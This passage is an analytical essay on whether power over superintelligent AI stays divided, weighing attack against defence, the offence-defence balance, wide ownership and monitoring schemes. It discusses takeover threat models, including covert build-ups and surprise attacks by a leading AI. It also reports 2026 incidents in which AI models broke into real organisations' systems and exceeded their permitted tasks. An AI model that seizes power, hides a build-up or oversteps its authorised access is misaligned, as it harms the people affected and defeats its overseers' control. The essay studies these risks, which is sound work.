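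The example mostly supports this, but with an exception that they do not discuss. This calculation keeps the values of 100 for victory and 20 for a failed attack, and assigns 65 to surviving behind a defence and 0 to destruction. Against a rival that is sure to defend, attacking is worth about 45 on average and defending 65. Against a rival that is sure to attack, attacking is worth 50 and defending 45. A rival that attacks has no defence, so whichever side is really ahead wins outright, and an even chance of victory is worth more than a 69 per cent chance of survival. Attacking becomes the better choice once the holder thinks its rival is more than about 80 per cent likely to attack. Doubt about who leads therefore stops discouraging attack when each side strongly expects the other to attack, unless they regard destruction as far worse than these values suggest.

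### More rivals

To hold power alone, a leader has to defeat every rival, so each additional rival means another attack that has to succeed. The leader must also divide its effort among these attacks, which slows each one. Both effects favour defence, and so does the larger number of holders that might retaliate if an attack fails.

The rivals close behind the leader are the ones that protect a division of power. In the example, C adds very little protection because it is so far behind that A beats it almost every time. A's chance of disabling both rivals is still about 0.62 if it can attack them at once, but if preparing for two targets takes A another 30 days, its chance against B falls to 0.38.

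Several close rivals are harder to disable than one, but less so if they run similar systems. Suppose A has five followers, each 90 days behind. If A's success against each were independent of the rest, its chance of beating all five would be 0.62^5, or about 0.09. But if all five run similar systems and one method of attack works on all of them, an attack that is fast against one is fast against the others, and the chance of beating all five is about 0.34. With ten followers, the two figures are 0.008 and about 0.25. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend variety among AI systems, since an attacker would have to prepare different attacks for different weaknesses.

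A leader could also disable only some of its rivals. For example, A could disable C, which is nearly defenceless, and leave B alone. Power would still be divided between two holders, so the outcome would count as multipolar in the model, even though the original division among three was not stable.

### Ways to lower the leader's chance

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think divided power would be safer for people, and they recommend several ways to make it more likely. The example gives a rough idea of how much each measure might achieve. A starts with a 0.62 chance of success against B and needs 0.625 to attack.

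| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| B's engineers begin its defence 45 days early | A's chance falls to 0.27 |
| Scarce resources double attack and defence times | A's chance falls to 0.26 |
| Unfamiliar systems add 30 days to A's attack | A's chance falls to 0.38 |
| A is only half sure that it leads | A's chance falls to 0.31 |
| A failed attack is worth 0 instead of 20 | A needs a chance of 0.70 |
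| Victory is worth 80 instead of 100 | A needs a chance of 0.83 |

Starting on defence early looks like the best of these. Developers could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before a more capable AI exists, perhaps using today's AI. Every day gained this way offsets a day of lag. The same repairs would make it harder for an AI that escaped control to harm people, so they are useful whatever happens between rivals.

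Scarce resources may protect the leader's rivals less than they seem to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that an AI with fewer chips would need longer to attack and to defend, while the lag stayed the same. But developers also use chips for research, so a shortage might lengthen the lag too. If all three times and their spreads double, A's chance returns to exactly 0.62.

They suggest hiding information from the leader to make it less confident of winning. This has a similar flaw, because it works only if the leader already expected to win. If secrecy doubles A's uncertainty about its margin, A's estimated chance of winning with a 90-day lead falls from 0.62 to 0.56. With a 45-day lead it rises from 0.27 to 0.38, because a leader that expected to lose is now less sure of losing. Secrecy would then prompt a leader that needs a chance of at least 0.3 to attack when it would otherwise have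 held back.

Developers could make victory less tempting by designing AIs with limited aims, for instance ones that care little about the distant future and so gain little from ruling alone. Each developer would have to build this into its own system, and one commenter on the draft asked why a developer careless enough to produce a hostile AI would adopt such safeguards. Rivals can make a failed attack more damaging to the attacker without its cooperation, by being valuable trading partners or by being able to hit back.

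Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have doubts about two of their own proposals. More AI projects would shorten the lags between projects, but would also make it harder for people to agree never to build power-seeking AI, or to detect and shut down systems that escape. Greater variety among AI systems could slow each attack, but a method of aligning one system may then not work on another.

### How much depends on the assumptions

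The model's most extreme simplification is that timing alone decides who wins. An attack succeeds completely if it arrives even a day before the defence is finished and fails completely otherwise, however capable either side is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point to alternative models from the economics of conflict, in which each side's resources determine its probability of winning.

One such formula uses the ratio between the two sides. If A and B stand for their strengths, A wins with probability A^m/(A^m + B^m), where m sets how much an advantage counts. In the example, A's score is always 1.41 times B's, so its chance of winning is the same every month, at 0.59 if m is 1 and 0.80 if m is 4, and A has no reason to hurry or to wait. Another formula uses the gap, 1/(1 + e^(−k(A − B))), where k has a similar role to m. With k at 0.01, A's chance climbs from 0.60 in month 3 to 0.76 in month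 12, so A benefits from waiting.

The shape of the takeoff could also matter a great deal if relative strength decides conflicts. Bostrom described a project with a six-month lead that needs nine months to get from human level to the point where progress speeds up, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It would get there three months before its rival's progress had even sped up. In the simple model, which leaves out the shape of the takeoff, this would matter only if it changed the attack time, the defence time or the lag.

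Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a leader's chance of winning should stay constant or rise over time if capability grows at least linearly. That holds for the gap formula but not for the ratio formula. Under linear growth, the ratio of a leader's 100 points to a rival's 70 shrinks, and with m at 1 the leader's chance falls from 0.59 to 0.51 within five years. This matters because they use the claim to argue that a leader would have a growing incentive to break any bargain.

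They mostly assume that the two sides cannot avoid a conflict by making a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein later used a model in which war happens only when bargaining breaks down instead, though he considered such breakdowns especially likely between AI and humans.

The model also assumes a single round in which both attack and defence are permanent, which seems unrealistic. A defence that holds in month 4 might not hold in month 12, when A's score is about two and a half times as high. If B had to survive four separate contests, each with a 0.27 chance of defeat, it would lose at least one with a probability of 0.72. But assuming that attacks are permanent also overstates the attacker's advantage. Wrecked data centres can be rebuilt, and an attack that sets B back only six months extends A's lead but makes B an enemy. In a longer contest, B could also study a failed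 attack, repair the weakness and retaliate.

The calculation also assumes, for simplicity, that A and B work at the same speed. A is more capable than B at any given moment, so it may plan faster. But if the leader spends an extra 30 days making sure its AI will obey, its chance of success falls from 0.62 to 0.38. A reckless follower could therefore benefit from a leader's caution. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also mention that aligning an AI might make it slightly less capable than an unaligned one.

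The commenter who questioned the safeguards also expected models to favour the leader more as they became more realistic. A superintelligent leader could spend its whole lead gathering information and resources, and use them in ways that nobody had listed beforehand, rather than choosing between one "attack" and one "defence". For example, if A delays B's project by 30 days without a recognisable attack, B's lag becomes 120 days and A's chance rises to 0.82.

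This is a good objection, but making the model more realistic also helps the follower. In the model, B is helpless until its own takeoff is over. A real rival would already have engineers, older AI systems and, if it is a state, armed forces that do not depend on its newest AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves consider the model a poor guide to a conflict between AI and people, which they think would look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. A leader facing a nuclear-armed state would have to fight both kinds of conflict at once, so its attack time would have to cover the slower of the two. Even if three months were plenty of time to break into the rival's computers, it might be far too short to disarm it.

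## Whether attack beats defence between superintelligent rivals

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a finished defence stops every attack. If some weapon can get through any defence B could build, B can't save itself by working faster and must rely on threats, treaties or A's goodwill. Whether such weapons exist depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or harder it is to attack successfully than to defend.

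Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war between states is far more likely when conquest is easy. But a shift towards attack doesn't necessarily make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to fight. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. A large advantage for attack makes war likely, but the war is short and comparatively small. Between superintelligent rivals, even a short war with few deaths could end the division of power by leaving one of them ruling the rest.

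### What kind of weapon would end a division of power

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre tried to work out which weapons would make divided power fail. Tyre started from Yudkowsky's argument that the first people to build a superintelligence must use it for a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is a microscopic weapon that a superintelligence could invent, make for almost nothing and use on everyone at once.

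Three properties of that weapon make the pivotal act look necessary. The weapon is easier to use than to stop. It depends more on intelligence than on resources, so a slightly smarter side beats a much larger one, and it is also cheap. Tyre concludes that divided power is in danger if some way of fighting has either of the first two properties and is also cheap or easy to hide.

Cost matters because other holders can enforce a ban on an expensive weapon. Nuclear weapons strongly favour attack, and a state can do little against a nuclear strike except threaten to retaliate. But they need scarce uranium and a long, complicated development programme, so only about nine states have them. Tyre sees very little hope that the world could have prevented their spread or use if anyone had been able to make them from household materials.

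To illustrate the second property, Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones, one smarter than the other, and asks how many more drones the less intelligent one would need to make up the difference. We can estimate this roughly using the example of A, B and C. Suppose a side's strength is its resources multiplied by its capability to the power k, where a high k means intelligence matters a lot. A's score is 1.41 times B's and 2.83 times C's.

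| k | Resources B needs to match A | Resources C needs to match A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times A's | 2.8 times A's |
| 5 | 5.7 times A's | 181 times A's |
| 10 | 32 times A's | About 33,000 times A's |

A large state could make up for a three-month lag by outspending its rival if k were 1, but almost nobody could if k were 10. Tyre gives no such figures, and notes that the trade-off probably changes with the level of intelligence, so evidence from human wars may not carry over.

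Even if resources decide every kind of conflict, the smarter side could first become richer by selling better products, investing more successfully or improving its AI faster, and only then attack. Tyre expects that to take months or years, which would at least give the others time to notice.

### The attacker's choice of front

Tyre thinks a weapon of the dangerous kind probably exists, because the attacker chooses where to fight and needs an advantage on only one front. If there are 20 possible kinds of attack, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of favouring the attacker, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). The same reasoning applies to whether there is a front where intelligence beats resources.

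Tyre also argues that if defence happened to have the advantage, that advantage wouldn't last. Mounted knights overcame the phalanx, and longbows and firearms later overcame the knights. Those changes took centuries, but new generations of AI might arrive only months apart, and each could open up technologies that shift the balance between attack and defence.

One reader of the post replied that history contains few weapons that strongly favour attack. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine but still failed to overrun it. Winning on one front also doesn't guarantee winning the war. In the First World War, German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the Atlantic, but Germany still lost.

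This reply changes the arithmetic a lot. If only a tenth of the fronts that favour attack could decide a whole war, the chance that any of the 20 is decisive falls from 64 per cent to about 10. But if every new generation of AI opened 20 fresh fronts, the chance would climb back to 63 per cent after ten generations. The historical examples are therefore a good answer to the claim that defence must already be hopeless, but a weaker one to the claim that new technologies will keep resetting the balance, unless those technologies arrive more slowly than Tyre expects or mostly resemble old ones.

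Tyre was unsure what to make of the objection and offered two partial answers. First, most aggressors want to take something, so they avoid destroying it. If Russia had wanted only to annihilate Ukraine, its nuclear weapons would have been enough. AIs might fight to the death more often if they wanted to remove a future competitor. Second, one-sided conflicts tend to end quickly or never begin, so the wars people remember are mostly ones in which neither attack nor defence had a great advantage.

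The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, partly because the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear trend over the centuries. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe objected that deaths do not measure the balance. This seems right, because a weapon so destructive that nobody dares to fight would reduce deaths while making attack easier, as nuclear weapons may have done.

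*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* supports Tabarrok's side by comparing fears of a severe imbalance between attack and defence to predictions of collapse when oil ran short. High prices gave people a reason to find more oil, and successful attacks likewise give them a reason to pay for defence. This incentive works when the victims survive the first attacks and have time to respond, which Tyre doubts.

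### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

The balance between attack and defence can also depend on how much both sides spend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a border wall. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, probably in part because of its cost, and in 1940 Germany attacked through the gap. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have benefited more than Germany.

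They found the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose B's software contains N flaws. A finds a of them to exploit, while B finds d and repairs them. If both search at random and independently, the expected number of flaws that A can still use is

a × (N − d)/N

With 100 flaws, this gives the following results.

| Flaws B finds and repairs | Usable flaws if A searches equally hard | Usable flaws if A finds 1.41 times as many | Flaws A must find to expect one usable |
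|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 13 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 19 | 26 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 | 2 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 | 4 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker at first, because most of the flaws it finds are ones the defender has missed. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, because it has repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same shift from attack to defence in ground invasions, where a large enough defending army leaves no weak point in its line.

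A's lead also matters less towards the bottom of the table. When B has found 90 flaws, A can find all 100 and still have only ten to use, one more than an equal rival would have. But if a single flaw is enough to get in, the last column matters most. B is fairly safe only when it has found almost every flaw, and most of that safety comes from the last few repairs.

Together, four conditions are enough to produce this turn to defence, though it could also happen without all of them. First, the defender wins wherever it has full cover, as B does when it repairs a flaw. Second, the defender can eventually cover every point. Third, until then, there are gaps that the attacker can use. Fourth, the attacker gains nothing overall if it fails at every point.

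Missile defence fails the second condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile and each has an even chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through. On average, 2.5 get through out of 10, and 25 out of 100, so the attacker gains as both sides grow. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence might eventually work against swarms of drones, which can hover and coordinate, but they leave attacks with pathogens to later work.

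The software result also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Suppose B has repaired 90 per cent of its flaws, then replaces half its software with unchecked code that has as many flaws as the old code originally had. Its coverage falls to 45 per cent, and A needs to find about two flaws instead of ten to get one that B has not repaired. This is the same problem as Tyre's reset on a smaller scale, and AI that writes code quickly could cause it every month.

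Another assumption, that both sides' tools improve together, matters more for a race between unequal holders. If A could find 90 flaws while B still found only ten, A would have 81 to use. But similar AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help B. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but expected it to favour defence in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

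### What computer security showed in 2026

In 2026 AI rapidly increased the number of discoveries that help attackers and the number that help defenders. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reported the clearest result for attackers. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a method of digitally signing messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000, with light guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

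A discovery like this takes few resources, and a holder could easily keep it secret, so it is close to the kind of weapon that worries Tyre. But this one harmed nobody. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) points out that HAWK was still experimental. Larger keys also remained impractical to break. Designers publish such schemes so that others can attack them before anyone relies on them, and here the process worked. The result would have been much more dangerous if the scheme had been in use and the finder had said nothing.

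In the same work, the model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, in about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. An attacker can often skip that month by trying the method to see whether it works. A defender who has to check every report, write a repair and install it without breaking anything can't work as fast as the model can search for attacks.

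Machine-checked proof may remove part of this bottleneck. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, used to take experts years. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing widely used open-source code. The proofs are too long for a person to read, but a much smaller program can check them.

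In the flaw search, a proof puts B in the bottom row of the table for one class of flaw, since A can't find flaws that don't exist. But the class is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks when data enters through 239 particular test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a simplified model of the chip and operating system. They don't cover attacks that enter another way or exploit a fault in the real chip. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification and says AI has made it mainstream, but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

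Most real systems have no such protection, as several accidents showed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed Claude Mythos 5 to use the internet. The model went beyond its permitted task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

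The models had been set an exercise with their usual safeguards off, and nobody had planned an attack on the organisations they entered. A holder that planned one would presumably get further. The cases are weaker evidence about well-defended targets such as military networks. They were also rare, since a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

The delay in finding one of these intrusions is more worrying for a division of power. The intrusion took place in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company discovered it only in August. If a developer can overlook its own model's intrusion for more than six months, a rival with far fewer records might never learn who had attacked it.

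The incidents also bear on whether holders would control such a conflict. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A system with those faults might attack a rival that its holder had meant to leave alone.

On this evidence, most software in late 2026 is still in the upper half of the table, where better tools help attackers. The proofs are good evidence that software can move to the lower half. How long that takes depends on how quickly the owners of ordinary systems adopt such proofs, and old equipment that nobody maintains may never move.

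### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposes "defensive acceleration", which means developing defensive technology faster than the means of attack. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, describe four kinds of technology that it covers: large-scale physical protection, defence against disease, computer security, and protection against manipulation.

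Buterin applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, the leading AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest can surely install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

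Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these make an 18-fold reduction. He gives a range of ten- to twentyfold and thinks this would stop even measles, but that is true only near the top of the range. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so after a tenfold cut each case would still infect more than one other person.

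Such defences can be useful even if they are imperfect. An AI that already holds a strong position has good reason not to try an attack that would probably fail in part. In the example, this lowers the value of a failed attack, so A needs a better chance of success before it attacks.

Buterin is more confident about software. He expects defence to win in the end because developers will be able to run the best flaw-finder on their own code before releasing it. He accepts that in the short term, an attacker who alone had a superintelligent flaw-finder would find many flaws. He adds that if vast numbers of superintelligent AIs cannot write secure code for the few systems that keep people alive, they are probably less powerful than the scenario supposes. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have their own AI that runs locally and is loyal to them, starting with politicians, officials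 and others who make important decisions.

Buterin acknowledges that all this depends on three conditions. Local authorities must control physical security without being controlled by the leading AI. That AI must be unable to break into everyone's defences at once. It must also not dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to prepare. Because these conditions fail if one holder gets far ahead, Buterin favours spreading technology to keep a balance of power, but not speeding up the most advanced AI. He also prefers making targets harder to hit over hunting for every possible attacker, since a powerful AI could take over a global surveillance system and use it for its own ends.

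The main objection is that defences have to be in place almost everywhere before the capabilities they guard against spread, and societies rarely prepare that early or that widely. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He noted that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences against the next pandemic.

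Arithmetic supports the claim about coverage. Suppose each case of a disease would normally infect 15 other people, and Buterin's measures cut transmission 18-fold wherever they are in place. The measures would have to cover about 99 per cent of contacts between people to stop the disease spreading. If each case would normally infect three others, 71 per cent would be enough. Partial coverage therefore helps against ordinary threats, but an attacker who can choose the disease will choose one contagious enough to require 99 per cent coverage.

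Whether defence works also depends on who builds it. Abram Demski pointed out in the same discussion that the best AIs in *AI 2027* are all on one side, so they could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a bad version of it. Tom Davidson, another participant, suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat any good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what such a gap meant. The comparison would also miss any defence that the human experts hadn't thought of.

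Kokotajlo accepted that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could deploy countermeasures quickly enough. But he worried that a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. B is exactly three months behind in the example, and the top American companies are even closer in late 2026. But he expected making an AI trustworthy to take a company more than three months, which would put a careful B over six months behind a careless A. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin conceded that after a sudden enough leap, whoever made it could take over everything.

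Davidson replied that a delay of six months seems manageable, because large physical defences and an AI takeover would both take years. Much therefore depends on Tyre's condition about cost. If A must build new factories and fleets of machines before it can attack, B can see them being built and has time to respond. If the weapon is cheap, A can attack without years of construction, while B still has to fit filters in millions of buildings.

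## What changes when thousands or millions hold such systems

A cheap weapon is more dangerous when more people can build it. Two governments might both decide never to use one, but a million private holders will not all make the same choice. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues that wide ownership probably ends in disaster even if every AI does exactly what its holder tells it.

### From obedient AI to a surprise attack

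Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, reasons in five steps.

1. The first advanced AIs will obey the people who run them. Those people like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average. Obedience also looks easier to build than good values, and it lets developers correct mistakes as they go.
2. The first holder will probably not stop others from building their own. If AI improves gradually, the holder would have to break into rival projects' computers and then watch everyone for new ones, which might fail or start a nuclear war.
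3. More and more holders will therefore have AI that can improve itself.
4. Sooner or later, one of them will order its AI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, use them to become more intelligent, and invent new weapons. If the factories are too easy to find, the AI can build underground or far from Earth.
5. Whoever does this first probably wins, which favours the most vicious holder.

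After two days of discussion with readers, Herd changed the second step and now expects the first groups to try to stop the others despite the risk. He also thinks the world could survive a handful of systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely.

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Herd adds that earlier kinds of power did not let their owners quickly create new kinds of power. He compares AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke" and argues that a balance cannot settle if the players' abilities keep changing. His argument applies only to AI that could take over, invent superweapons or rapidly build better AI, and he thinks today's open-weight models probably make the world safer. He uses his conclusions to defend concentrated control, though he is unsure of them.

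The secret build-up is the most doubtful step, because the plotter has to overtake everyone who builds openly. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of the leader's chips and factories, and the leader's double every six months. If the plotter's double every month, it catches up in about a year, but by then its hidden site has grown 4,000-fold. If they double no faster than the leader's, it never catches up. Herd seems to assume that the plotter grows faster because it ignores limits that the others respect. That is possible, but a leader that noticed could drop those limits too, and it would start with far more. The plotter could win without catching up only if it found a weapon of the kind Tyre described, which depends more on intelligence than on resources and is cheap or easy to hide.

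### Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma

Herd compares the situation to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if nobody attacked. The values from the earlier example of A and B fit this pattern: 100 for victory, 70 for peace, 20 for a failed attack and 0 for destruction.

| One holder's choice | If all the others hold back | If another holder attacks |
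|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 20 |
| Hold back | 70 | 0 |

Attacking is better in both columns only because the table assumes that a surprise attack on peaceful rivals always works. If it works half the time, its value falls from 100 to 60, and holding back is better as long as everyone else does the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which peace can last only while the players trust each other. With these values, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if a surprise attack succeeds more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

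Trust becomes harder as the number of holders grows. In the stag hunt above, a holder should hold back if the chance that all the others will do so is more than two in three. If each of the others is 1 per cent likely to attack, that chance is 96 per cent with five holders. With 42 holders, it drops just below two in three, and even a holder that wants peace does better to attack first.

Repeated interaction often makes cooperation possible, because the others can punish a cheat in later rounds. If holding back were worth 70 a round, and an attack brought 100 for one round and then a long fight worth 20 a round, holding back would be better for anyone who valued each round at least 0.375 times as much as the one before. But a complete seizure leaves nobody to punish the attacker, who collects 100 in every later round too. Repeated interaction can therefore discourage theft, sabotage and other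 harm that the victims survive, but it does little to discourage a final attack that is likely to work.

Early detection helps more. Suppose a plotter builds up in secret for a year, the attack then succeeds nine times in ten, and discovery during the build-up counts as failure. A 3 per cent chance of discovery each month is just enough to bring the plotter's overall chance of success below 62.5 per cent. If the build-up takes only three months, the monthly chance has to be about 11.5 per cent.

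All this applies to holders who would rather live in peace than fail in an attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) points out that a large population also contains an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Threats do not deter these people, so others have to stop them, which makes the number of holders matter a great deal.

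### How the risk grows with the number of holders

If each of N holders independently has a yearly chance p of seizing power, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) uses the same reasoning to estimate how long a civilisation lasts. It gives the number of years until the chance of disaster reaches 50 per cent as ln 0.5/(N × ln(1 − p)). With an invented p of 0.1 per cent, the two formulas give these results.

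| Holders | Yearly risk of a seizure | Time until the risk reaches 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 139 years |
| 9 | 0.9% | 77 years |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8 months |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 6 hours |

The table includes a row for nine holders because nine states have nuclear weapons, and Herd sees their long standoff as the closest precedent. The world has avoided nuclear war between them for about as long as the 77 years in the table, and for much of that time fewer than nine states had the bomb. That record fits a risk of 0.1 per cent per state as well as a much smaller one, so it is weak evidence on whether a larger group would be safe.

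The same arithmetic applies to holders who destroy civilisation instead of ruling it. Sotos assumes that 3,000 molecular biologists know how to cause a collapse and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation then has an even chance of lasting 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, that falls to 23 years. An earlier version of the model, in Sotos' *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), used data from the medical database PubMed and predicted a median lifespan of decades to centuries.

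Sotos concludes that superintelligence hardly matters, because one that is 100 times as dangerous as a biologist adds only as much risk as 100 more biologists. That reasoning holds for a single superintelligence acting alone. But if a million people each had an obedient one, they could all gain a biologist's abilities. If each person then posed a one-in-a-million risk a year, the total risk would reach 50 per cent in about eight months. Sotos expects narrower software, brilliant at biology and little else, to spread this ability sooner.

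The average risk can hide large differences between holders. Sotos shows that unequal chances can be converted into equal ones with nearly the same result if no holder's yearly chance is above about 10 per cent. If ten of the 1,000 holders each had a 10 per cent chance and the rest had none, the yearly risk would be 65 per cent, about the same as in the table. But checks on who gets a system could remove almost all of that risk if they identified those ten.

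The holders' chances may also depend on each other. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that this year's technology makes a seizure possible. If it does, each holder has a 1 per cent chance of success; otherwise none can succeed. Each holder's average chance is still 0.1 per cent, but the yearly risk can no longer exceed 10 per cent. The table below shows this case and two others in which the holders' chances are independent but defenders stop most of the attempts that would have succeeded.

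| Holders | Independent | Shared technology | Defenders stop 90% | Defenders stop 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 10% | Almost 100% | 63% |

Shared technology gives lasting protection only if new technology doesn't bring new risks. If each year's technology brings a new one in ten risk, the total risk with 1,000 holders reaches 65 per cent within ten years. Stopping nine attempts in ten only offsets a tenfold rise in the number of holders. To make a million holders as safe as five, defenders would have to stop all but one in 200,000 attempts.

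These calculations also assume that a holder's chance of seizing power does not fall as the number of rivals grows, although more rivals are harder to beat. If that chance fell in proportion to the number of holders, the yearly risk of a seizure would stay at 0.5 per cent with five holders or a million. This is a good reason to doubt that wide ownership must end in one holder's rule. But having more rivals does not protect against a holder who only wants to destroy, because that holder does not have to beat them.

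### The monitoring dilemma

Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret, since physicists everywhere would eventually have found it. In his optimistic version, some cities are destroyed, and states then ban glass, pay informers, raid homes and execute people on the spot for having banned materials.

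Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies develop far stronger policing or global governance than they have today. He counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Full protection against inventions this destructive would require real-time worldwide surveillance, which in some cases would have to be in place before anyone made the discovery. Narrower measures can help with known dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine.

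Narrow measures are harder to design against an AI that can invent weapons nobody has thought of. Herd also expects factories and computers to become smaller and more efficient, and to spread underground, under water and into space. Monitors would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller sites in more detail, and whoever ran such a system would have enormous power. People who spread AI widely to avoid concentrating power might then need to concentrate it anyway to keep the AI safe.

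False suspicions would add to that power. If 1,000 of a million holders were plotting an attack, and monitors wrongly suspected only 1 per cent of the others, the monitors would have to investigate about 10,000 innocent people. Whoever decided which suspicions to act on could easily target political opponents.

Herd suggests that several parties could run the monitoring together, an idea he had earlier credited to Steve Omohundro. Encryption would divide trust among them, and AIs that the public could check would answer security questions without revealing anything else. A design could split the key to the data among seven governments and require at least five to agree before anyone could read it. If each government independently had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that five or more were corrupt would be 0.02 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single monitor. But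 any three could block an investigation by refusing to agree, and the chance that at least three were corrupt would be 2.6 per cent. If five of the seven were close allies, most of the protection would disappear.

Encryption also protects only the data. Someone still has to place sensors where plotters might hide and use force against those who ignore an order to stop, and they could use that force for other purposes. Herd wrote in 2024 that he did not know whether private monitoring on this scale was possible, and the later essay does not describe a working design.

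Another proposal would let a few holders keep the strongest AI and use it to prevent superweapons, while everyone else had weaker systems as a counterweight. Herd compares this to the argument that an armed population makes tyranny more costly, even though it could not defeat an army. He doubts the comparison holds, because past rulers needed soldiers and workers who might refuse to obey, while a ruler with superintelligence would not need them and could also control what people heard about any resistance. Much would depend on whether the strength of weak systems adds up. A million systems, each a thousandth as strong as the leader's, would together be 1,000 times as strong as the leader's if it did, but only a thousandth as strong if only the best system counted. The weaker systems would also have to be too weak to build stronger AI, and Herd thinks that limit would be hard to get right.

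### Stopping the spread with a pivotal act

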